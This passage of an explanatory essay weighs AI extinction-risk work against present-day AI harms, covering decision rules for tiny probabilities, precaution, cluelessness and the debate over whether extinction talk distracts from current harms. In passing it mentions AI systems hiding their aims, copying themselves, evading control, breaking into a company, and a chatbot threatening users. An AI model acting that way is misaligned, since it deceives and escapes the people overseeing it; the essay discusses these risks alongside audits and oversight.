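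A rule of precaution against irreversible loss also favours the safety programme. Its strictest version puts any reduction in extinction risk ahead of any harm from which society can recover, so it favours the programme unless the programme doesn't reduce the risk at all. A more moderate government might count each death in an extinction ten times because nobody would be left to recover, which makes the break-even point one in 80 million. But someone who spends years in prison for another person's crime doesn't get those years back either, so a defender of the rule has to explain why losses that are permanent for one person count for less than a loss that is permanent for everyone.

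The table shows when the safety programme wins. For Karnofsky's adjustment, it uses the bell-shaped prior and the midpoint of the range.

| Rule | Counting people alive now | Counting 100 trillion future lives |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | It cuts the risk by more than 1 in 8 million | More than 1 in 100 billion |
| Ignore chances below 1 in 10 million | More than 1 in 8 million | At least 1 in 10 million |
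| Karnofsky's adjustment | The error is below 43% of the estimate | Below 0.4% |
| Weigh the worst case against the best | The worst case gets less than 87.5% of the weight | Less than 99.999% |
| Count deaths in an extinction tenfold | More than 1 in 80 million | More than 1 in a trillion |

### Reckless, timid or inconsistent

Beckstead and Thomas show that every rule for tiny probabilities has an unattractive consequence. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability $0.999^2$, and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1 per cent. After 50,000 trades, the person dies that night, holding a ticket worth $10^{50{,}000}$ years that had less than one chance in $10^{21}$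 of working.

Someone who accepts every trade is reckless, Beckstead and Thomas's word for fanatical. If she stops at some point, she is timid, because she turns down a vastly larger prize to avoid a very slightly lower chance of winning. The only alternative is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which is inconsistent. Jeffrey Sanford Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, notes that fanaticism also applies to disasters. For every bad outcome, a fanatic thinks that a tiny chance of some extreme disaster would be worse.

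Recklessness has stranger consequences once infinite payoffs are possible. Beckstead and Thomas describe a civilisation that is nearly certain it can never achieve anything infinitely good. If its members were reckless, they would probably still spend almost all their resources looking for a way to do so, instead of building the excellent society they could have.

Timidity can make decisions on Earth depend on events in places nobody can reach. It is usually justified by claiming that value has an upper limit. If enough good things had already happened in remote galaxies, the universe might be close to that limit, and greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of very poor people would have only trivial value.

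Maximising expected value with no upper limit on value is reckless, and ignoring small chances is timid. Karnofsky's adjustment revises people's estimates of a programme's effects before they decide. It doesn't resolve the paradox, in which the devil offers exact probabilities that need no adjustment.

Beckstead and Thomas add that being unsure which theory is right may not help people avoid recklessness. If people handle moral uncertainty by maximising expected utility, giving any credence to a reckless theory tends to make them reckless too. Beckstead and Thomas think this might be a reason to handle moral uncertainty differently.

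### Are the probabilities really tiny?

Many people who work on AI safety reply that the paradox doesn't apply to their case, because they think the risk is closer to one in 10 or one in 100 than to one in a quadrillion. "Most* small probabilities aren't pascalian" argues that even one in a million is not small enough to ignore. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and these failures cause a fatal crash on fewer than one in a million flights. Airlines still train pilots to handle engine failure, and nobody considers that training an example of Pascal's mugging.

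The reply needs one correction, because a high risk of catastrophe does not mean that a particular project is likely to prevent it. If a stranger offered to stop a war by casting a spell, the likelihood of war would be no reason to pay him. Even if the risk is 10 per cent, the safety programme in the example changes it by at most one in a million, which is the post's threshold.

A commenter on the post suggested that the evidence behind a probability matters more than its size. In a large election, the chance that one vote decides the result may be below one in a million, but it can be estimated with well-understood models, and the number of people affected grows with the size of the electorate. If astronomers could show from good data that a new telescope had a one in a trillion chance of averting extinction, the commenter would accept that estimate too. On this view, many AI estimates are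 weak because they could easily be wrong by several orders of magnitude.

That objection applies more to some people than to others. Tarsney's calculation depended on tiny probabilities on some plausible views, whereas Shulman and Thornley's did not. A longtermist who relies on $10^{52}$ future lives to make up for weak evidence is much closer to Pascal's position than an official who thinks a project might cut the risk to people alive now by one in 10,000.

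### Effects that nobody can foresee

Only the direct effect of the relief programme is certain, so it may not be the safe choice it has seemed so far. The people it helps will work, vote, have children and use resources, and their actions will affect others for centuries. Cluelessness is the worry that these unforeseeable effects may outweigh the foreseeable ones.

*Cluelessness* (Greaves 2016) distinguishes between simple and complex cluelessness about an act's long-run effects. In a simple case, holding a door open for a stranger might change whom he meets and therefore who is born a century later. There is no reason to expect the change to be good rather than bad, so Greaves thinks it is reasonable to treat the two possibilities as equally likely and ignore them. In complex cases there are reasons on both sides and no obvious way to weigh them. For example, saving children from malaria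 may change the size of a country's population, which might help or hurt its economy and environment. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis 2023) explains why such effects are unlikely to cancel out and may well matter more than the effects people can assess.

In "Maximal Cluelessness" (2021), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues that uncertainty about long-run effects can leave a donor with no grounds for preferring the Against Malaria Foundation to Make-A-Wish. The malaria charity saves a child's life for roughly $5,000, while Make-A-Wish spends about $7,500 on granting one sick child's wish, according to the forum post *Summary: Maximal Cluelessness*. Mogensen's argument concerns a donor who is so unsure about the long-run effects that she can't settle on one set of probabilities and considers a wide range of them reasonable. If she may rule out an option only when another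 does better on every set in the range, he argues, she has no grounds for preferring the malaria charity.

The same reasoning undermines both programmes in the example. If the unforeseen effects of each might be worth anything from minus 5,000 to plus 5,000 lives, then neither the 1,000 lives saved by the relief programme nor the 8,000 saved at best by the safety programme is enough to make it better on every reasonable set of probabilities. A critic of longtermism therefore can't use cluelessness against AI safety alone. Cluelessness is less of a problem for people who support relief because they owe the victims something, since that reason doesn't depend on the total of all consequences. Others may conclude that something is wrong with Mogensen's premises if they imply that providing malaria nets is no better than granting wishes.

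AI safety work might increase extinction risk, because research meant to make AI safe could also make it more capable. Suppose a safety programme could change the risk by anything from a one-in-a-million increase to a one-in-a-million reduction, with every value equally likely. Its expected value is then zero, so a relief programme with a positive expected value is the better choice. A commenter on "Most* small probabilities aren't pascalian" proposed a general test based on this reasoning, under which people should ignore an argument for doing something if it works just as well for doing the opposite. In Pascal's mugging, for example, a mugger promises Pascal a huge reward for handing over his wallet, but Pascal can ignore the promise because an unseen rival might reward him for keeping it.

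### Price's argument for taking low risks seriously

None of this shows that a government may ignore a danger until someone proves it. Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price, a philosopher and former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was responding to a *Nature* editorial that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering.

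Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing seven people. Engineers had warned the day before that cold weather could make the booster seals fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of one in 100,000, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put it at about one in 100. Those engineers also had no large set of past launches to count, so Price does not accept rough probabilities as a reason to do nothing.

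For AI, Price suggests a crude upper limit based on airline safety. About three serious accidents a year among 100,000 flights a day works out to roughly one per 10 million flights, and he thinks the acceptable risk from AI should be no higher than one in 10 million. The comparison is loose because the airline figure is per flight, while Price doesn't say whether the AI figure is per year, per model or for all time. Taken literally, his principle also implies a far lower limit, since extinction would kill tens of millions of times as many people as a plane crash.

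The principle is more convincing as a reason to investigate than as a number. Suppose the government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the safety programme cuts the risk by one in a million, and a 90 per cent chance that it does nothing. The programme is then worth 800 lives, so relief wins. If a study could first reveal which is true, the government could choose the better programme each time, and the expected value would be

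$$0.1\times 8{,}000+0.9\times 1{,}000=1{,}700 \text{ lives}$$

That is 700 more than choosing relief straight away. So even a government that would reject the safety programme today should pay quite a lot to find out whether it works, if research can answer the question.

Price expects the objection that his principle would let any sufficiently terrible story stop any activity. He replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny, and that the people raising the alarm include leading scientists. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on the same disputed estimates, and Price acknowledges that there are major figures on both sides.

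### The victims of precaution

Investigating a danger costs money, but measures taken against it can kill people. Sætra and Danaher (2023) warn in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* that if people exaggerate a risk, reducing it may do more harm than the risk itself, and society may lose many of AI's benefits.

Suppose a one-year pause would delay a medical AI system that could have saved 50,000 lives. If only the 8 billion people alive now count, the pause is worth it only if it cuts extinction risk by more than one in 160,000. A pause that cut the risk by one in a million would save 8,000 lives in expectation and lose 50,000. Like the victims of a reckless AI company, the people who died because of the delay would have had no say in the decision.

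Opponents of restrictions often argue that nobody should impose concrete harms on people for speculative benefits. Some harms of precaution are concrete, such as the salaries people lose when their employer has to close a project. But cures from AI systems that nobody has built are also speculative, so this rule would exclude part of the case against a pause as well as part of the case for it.

Precaution can also be a reason against delaying AI, because a system that detected new viruses early might prevent an extinction. Criminal courts, which Price cites as an example of placing the burden of proof where errors do the most harm, place it on the side that wants to take away somebody's freedom. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise place it on those who want to regulate AI. Price's principle is a good reply to people who refuse to consider extinction risk, but it doesn't establish how much a government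 may take from others to reduce that risk.

### Policies that survive the disagreement

A government that can't settle on a probability or a rule can look for a policy that does reasonably well under most of them. A third programme, for example, might spare 9,000 people the serious harm and cut extinction risk by half as much as the safety programme. If it turns out not to reduce extinction risk at all, it is worth 900 lives, only 100 fewer than the relief programme. If it reduces the risk as much as possible, it is worth 4,900 lives, compared with 8,000 for the safety programme. The third programme is the best of the three if the safety programme would cut the risk by between one in 40 million and about one in 4.4 million.

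Sætra and Danaher mention algorithm audits and bans on military AI as areas where people worried about extinction and people worried about present-day harms might cooperate. An audit can find that a system rejects honest benefit claimants, and auditors with enough access could also test whether it helps people make weapons or hides its mistakes. But the two kinds of test need different skills, so an audit designed for one purpose won't necessarily serve the other.

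Better isolation of AI systems during tests is another candidate. It would have protected Hugging Face from the attack in July 2026, whatever that attack implies about a future takeover, and it restricts nobody outside the AI companies. Keeping people able to run water and electricity supplies by hand is a similar measure, which would help in an ordinary cyberattack as well as in a struggle with a hostile AI.

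Legal liability and insurance work well for harms that leave someone to pay and someone to compensate. Neither would work after an extinction, so they can reduce that risk only indirectly, by making companies prevent the smaller accidents that might lead to it.

Burdensome restrictions are easier to defend if they are easy to reverse. A law that expires after two years unless legislators renew it does less damage if the danger turns out to be imaginary, but it gives less protection against a danger that arrives in the third year.

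## Does concern about extinction draw attention from present harms?

Some critics think that talking about extinction is itself harmful because it takes attention and money away from people whom AI is harming now. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Distraction Argument. An offer to fund policies that reduce both kinds of risk would not satisfy these critics.

### Four separate claims

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Days later, Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the social harms of AI, charged that concern about extinction draws attention from present harms. In a statement for DAIR (2023), the research institute she founded, she and her co-authors on an earlier paper about language models complained that the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already doing. They listed the exploitation of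 workers, "massive data theft", a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands.

*Nature* followed in June with the editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, which Price later answered. It makes two main complaints. One is that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete, which attracts investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. The other is that a narrow group of executives and technologists gets to dominate the conversation.

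That October, Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, warned that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones diverts resources and lawmakers' attention. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a 2025 paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Michele Loi, Angela Müller and Matthias Spielkamp added that longtermists have "outsized resources" and direct access to policymakers.

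These critics make claims about public attention, money, legislation and company influence, and any one could be true without the others. For example, a foundation might move its grants away from work on biased software while newspaper readers worry about the problem as much as ever.

All four claims are about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that grants for work on present-day harms rise from $100 million to $150 million a year while the extinction debate grows. If they would have risen to $200 million without the debate, the debate has cost that work $50 million a year. Rising attention or funding is therefore some evidence against distraction but can't rule it out.

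### Public attention

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the first claim with three online survey experiments. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 people from Britain and the United States in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

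Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how significant they would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. An asterisk marks a change that was still statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of effects they tested.

| What participants rated | First or second survey | Third survey |
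|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none of the effects were real, three or four would probably look significant by chance at the usual 5 per cent standard.

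The fall of 0.42 points in the last row is the only sign of distraction, and it narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction. It did not recur in the third survey, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. Its results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. Reading about extinction may therefore make present-day harms seem slightly less important, but a large effect is unlikely.

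Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. This should somewhat reassure critics who fear that the public has forgotten about bias and job losses.

But the experiments did not test one way distraction could happen, which is that coverage of extinction could displace coverage of present harms. An editor with room for one story about AI may choose one about extinction over one about wrongful arrests. In the experiments, reading about extinction did not replace reading about anything else, since the control group read nothing. The rating scales also let participants express more concern about every risk at once, but people have limited time to spend on those risks. The first two surveys also asked people to rank the risks, but the published article concentrates on the ratings.

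An analysis posted online in late 2023 looked at people's behavior rather than their survey answers. Its author works in AI governance and acknowledged being closer to the people worried about extinction than to those focused on present-day harms. Interest in extinction had jumped in spring 2023, after the release of GPT-4, the pause letter and the Center for AI Safety's statement. If that interest was drawing attention away from present-day harms, Google searches for those harms and for the people who campaign against them should have fallen.

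Attention to present harms mostly did not fall as interest in extinction grew. Searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose, and several critics of the extinction debate gained Twitter followers faster than before. In the study's estimates, a rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure normally varies) in searches about extinction went with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches for "copyright" and a rise of the same size in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

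Those estimates are weak evidence, as the author acknowledged. They hold only if nothing unmeasured affected both kinds of search, and a single news event could easily have done so. The search term "copyright" also covers far more than AI.

Experts' concerns are also spread across several dangers. In the survey for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, each expert chose the three areas of AI risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were the most common choice, at 27 per cent. About 22 per cent chose disinformation, and nearly the same share chose dangerous capabilities.

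All these figures predate September 2026, when Coxon's resignation made extinction a question for "lawmakers, investors and millions of ordinary people", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Within days, critics were again calling concern about extinction a distraction, as Ball did in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026). Weeks of television coverage could affect people differently from five headlines in a survey.

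*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, accepts that the experiments count against a simple version of the argument, that individuals become less concerned about present-day harms. It adds that the experiments do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' priorities. A foundation's board has a fixed budget and a Senate committee can hold a limited number of hearings, so either may face a trade-off that survey participants did not.

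### Money

Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. The nearest comparable figure for present-day harms is a joint pledge of more than $200 million that ten American philanthropies made in November 2023, without saying when they would spend it. The two sums are of similar size, but comparing grants with a pledge can't show which cause is receiving more.

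The size of the grants also doesn't show where the money would have gone otherwise. Open Philanthropy leans longtermist but also funds global health, so if it had spent less on alignment, malaria prevention might have gained more than campaigns against biased software. Richards and colleagues described this wider kind of competition in Noema, where they worried that concern about extinction from AI would distract people from climate change and pandemics.

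Grants to particular organisations are a more direct test. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, after the surge of interest in extinction. The annual amount rose from roughly $114,000 to $443,000. Also in August 2023, Ford gave Gebru's institute a new grant of $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three years in 2021.

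So the extinction debate did not immediately end these organisations' funding. But foundations can take many months to approve a grant, and Ford may have started considering these grants before extinction was in the news. The success of two applicants is also weak evidence about smaller groups that applied and failed, or never applied. And grants from 2023 do not show what foundations did in 2025 and 2026.

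Competition is more likely within AI safety research, where the same specialists could study how to control a superhuman system or how to make chatbots safer for people in distress, though some work might serve both purposes. Loi and colleagues complain that research on long-term existential risk takes a substantial portion of alignment funding, which can leave emotional manipulation of chatbot users neglected. Measuring the loss would require sorting alignment grants by the problem they address and asking the researchers what they would have studied instead.

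### Laws and company influence

Swoboda and colleagues examined the Distraction Argument premise by premise. In their version, the first premise is that the extinction debate increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, allows companies to focus those discussions on the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. The second premise is that a debate with these effects distracts from present-day harms. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether the extinction debate caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

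*Nature* claims that frightening descriptions of AI's power increased investors' interest. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. ChatGPT certainly explains why investors became interested, but frightening descriptions may have increased their interest further, and nobody seems to have measured that. Extra investment could also pay for work on present-day harms.

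Some critics object that executives dominate the discussion of extinction risk. Executives did sign the Center for AI Safety's statement, but so did many academics with no company to promote. Swoboda and colleagues add that executives have long dominated policy discussions in other industries, usually by playing down dangers, as tobacco and energy companies did.

Critics reply that AI is an unusual product because warnings about its danger also advertise its power. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) argues that technology leaders present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. In the Prospect article, the linguist Emily Bender objects that news coverage in September 2026 treated the wrong people as credible experts. She says it regarded industry insiders with awe, whether they were enthusiastic or afraid, and either ignored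 critics or treated them as token sceptics. Because her complaint is about who gets to speak, it would stand even if coverage of present-day harms had doubled.

Loi and colleagues say that AI companies find extinction a convenient subject because it costs them nothing. If AI remains controllable, their profits are safe, and if it kills everyone, profits no longer matter. Meanwhile, they can sponsor safety research and avoid questions about the harm their products do now.

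Company behaviour only partly fits this account. Nick Clegg, then an executive at Meta, made the distraction argument himself in 2023, warning that speculative predictions might crowd out nearer problems. In 2024 Google took its image generator offline after it produced historically inaccurate and biased pictures. Companies may lose little by talking about extinction, but laws intended to prevent it can burden them. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk in 2024, one of his reasons was the burden it might place on AI companies.

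Swoboda and colleagues point out that Newsom signed several laws against deepfakes in the same year as his veto, and that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses. California passed SB 53, a law on catastrophic risks, in 2025, so the veto is no longer good evidence that politicians avoid the subject. The state now has laws on both present harms and catastrophic risks, which counts against the idea that a legislature can deal with only one.

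Loi and colleagues describe one way longtermists might have influenced Congress. An Open Philanthropy fellowship placed Max Katz with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This is evidence that longtermists had access to Congress, but to show that they distracted senators from present-day harms, someone would have to identify a protection against those harms that the senators dropped or delayed as a result. Members of Congress introduced bills in 2023 on workers' rights, privacy, deepfakes and electoral interference, though introducing a bill is much easier than passing one.

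Critics have a better example in international summits. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered present-day harms to democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing national and international bodies were better placed to handle present-day harms, which is reasonable if those bodies have enough money and authority.

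At the Paris summit in 2025, policymakers moved away from existential risk, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. The article supports this shift for now, on the grounds that resources are limited and other AI risks are more urgent. The shift can also be used to test the Distraction Argument. If talk of extinction had been holding back action on present-day harms, that action should have sped up in the countries where such talk faded most.

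Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the Distraction Argument is largely unsupported, though they allow that some distraction may occur. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter and would have an interest in that conclusion. The paper's evidence about search trends and grants comes from the online analysis of late 2023, so the two studies do not independently confirm each other. Swoboda and colleagues make a stronger case that critics have assumed a cause without testing it than that there has been no distraction.

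The online analyst came to think that the whole dispute was a poor use of time. If extinction is a real possibility in the next few decades, it deserves attention even if other causes lose some, but if the risk is negligible, any attention to it is wasted. People who disagree about the size of the risk will therefore disagree about what counts as a distraction, even if they agree on every figure for grants and searches.

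### Could the two concerns help each other?

Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that present-day harms and extinction risk share root causes. Both helped collect signatures for the Center for AI Safety's statement, so they were responding to criticism of their own work.

The first cause is that developers don't know how to make AI do exactly what they intend. Brauner and Chan give the example of software meant to allocate health care to the patients who needed it most. It measured need by past spending, and it discriminated against Black patients because hospitals had spent less on them. A more powerful system pursuing a badly chosen goal could do much more damage.

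Competition rewards speed, and few people are held to account when AI causes harm. Microsoft rushed out its Bing chatbot, which then insulted and threatened users. The Dutch tax authority used AI-generated risk profiles to accuse families of fraud, and its demands for repayment pushed tens of thousands of them into poverty.

One of the two causes supports the argument better than the other. Programmers could fix the health software by choosing a better measure of need, but that would not help them control a superintelligence that hid its aims. A rule requiring companies to test products before release would be more useful for both purposes, because it would apply to the next chatbot as well as to a system that might escape its developer's control.

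Present-day harms might also make an existential catastrophe more likely. Benjamin Bucknall and Shiri Dori-Hacohen argued in 2022 that existing AI can be a risk factor, for example by spreading false information that makes a nuclear crisis or a pandemic harder to manage. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" existential risk, in which an advanced AI causes a sudden catastrophe, from "accumulative" risk. In the accumulative case, many smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes permanent collapse.

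Loi and colleagues sketch a similar sequence, in which human rights violations erode democracy, weaker democracies fail to cooperate, and without cooperation countries can't deal with threats to their existence. They consider this sequence about as plausible as a catastrophe from misaligned AI and complain that longtermists neglect it, but admit that the extent of this bias needs empirical research.

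The importance of accumulative risk depends on how many dangers it makes worse. Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war this century at one in 1,000. If AI-generated misinformation raised that by 5 per cent, it would add one chance in 20,000. But if weaker institutions raised all of Ord's risks by 5 per cent, his total of one in six would grow by about 0.8 percentage points, which is about eight times his estimate for nuclear war. The 5 per cent is an invented figure for illustration, and no one has shown how to measure the real one.

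Accumulative risk is also speculative, since nobody has seen AI harms add up to a permanent collapse, but its early steps are concrete and it does not require superintelligence. It gives longtermists a reason to care about some present-day harms, namely those that weaken society as a whole. A false face match that sends one innocent man to jail barely changes the risk to humanity, so a longtermist who considers only existential risk would still neglect that harm.

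Loi and colleagues see this as the main obstacle to cooperation. They accept that the two kinds of work could in theory inform each other, but think this fails when one side lets the interests of countless future people outweigh any present violation of rights. Their objection applies to people whose arguments rely on enormous future populations. It has much less force against Shulman and Thornley, who count benefits to people alive now, or against a longtermist who also accepts strict duties to victims.

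### Which remedies serve both?

Brauner and Chan propose independent audits, human oversight of critical decisions, public control over the supply of computing power and data, and more spending on AI safety. The table compares the first two with incident reporting and with remedies that mainly serve one purpose.

| Remedy | Use against present-day harms | Use against extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Have already found bias in facial recognition | Could detect systems that copy themselves or evade control |
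| Compulsory incident reports | Would reveal cases that journalists miss | Would reveal early failures, such as agents breaking into a company |
| Human oversight of critical decisions | An official checks a fraud accusation before demanding money | People keep control of weapons and essential services |
| Compensation for people falsely accused | Repairs some of the damage | Almost none |
| Removing biased or abusive training data | Reduces discrimination and abuse | Probably little |
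| Protecting a model's weights from theft | Little | Makes it harder to steal or release a dangerous model |
| Research on controlling superhuman AI | Little, unless the methods also work on today's systems | Directly relevant if such systems arrive |

The details of an incident-reporting law affect which AI problems regulators hear about. If the law required reports only after an injury or financial loss, regulators would learn about wrongly accused families but might never hear of an AI that tried to copy itself and failed. A rule limited to dangerous capabilities would have the opposite gap. Covering both would cost little more for a company that already has to keep records, though regulators would need staff who understood both kinds of report.

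Some remedies for present harms may conflict with those for extinction risk. The DAIR statement by Gebru and her co-authors calls for companies to disclose their training data and model designs so that outsiders can hold them responsible. People worried about extinction may fear that publishing the designs of the most capable models would help reckless developers build their own. A government could let accredited auditors inspect the details in private, but the workers, artists and immigrants whom the statement wants to include would have to trust the auditors' account.
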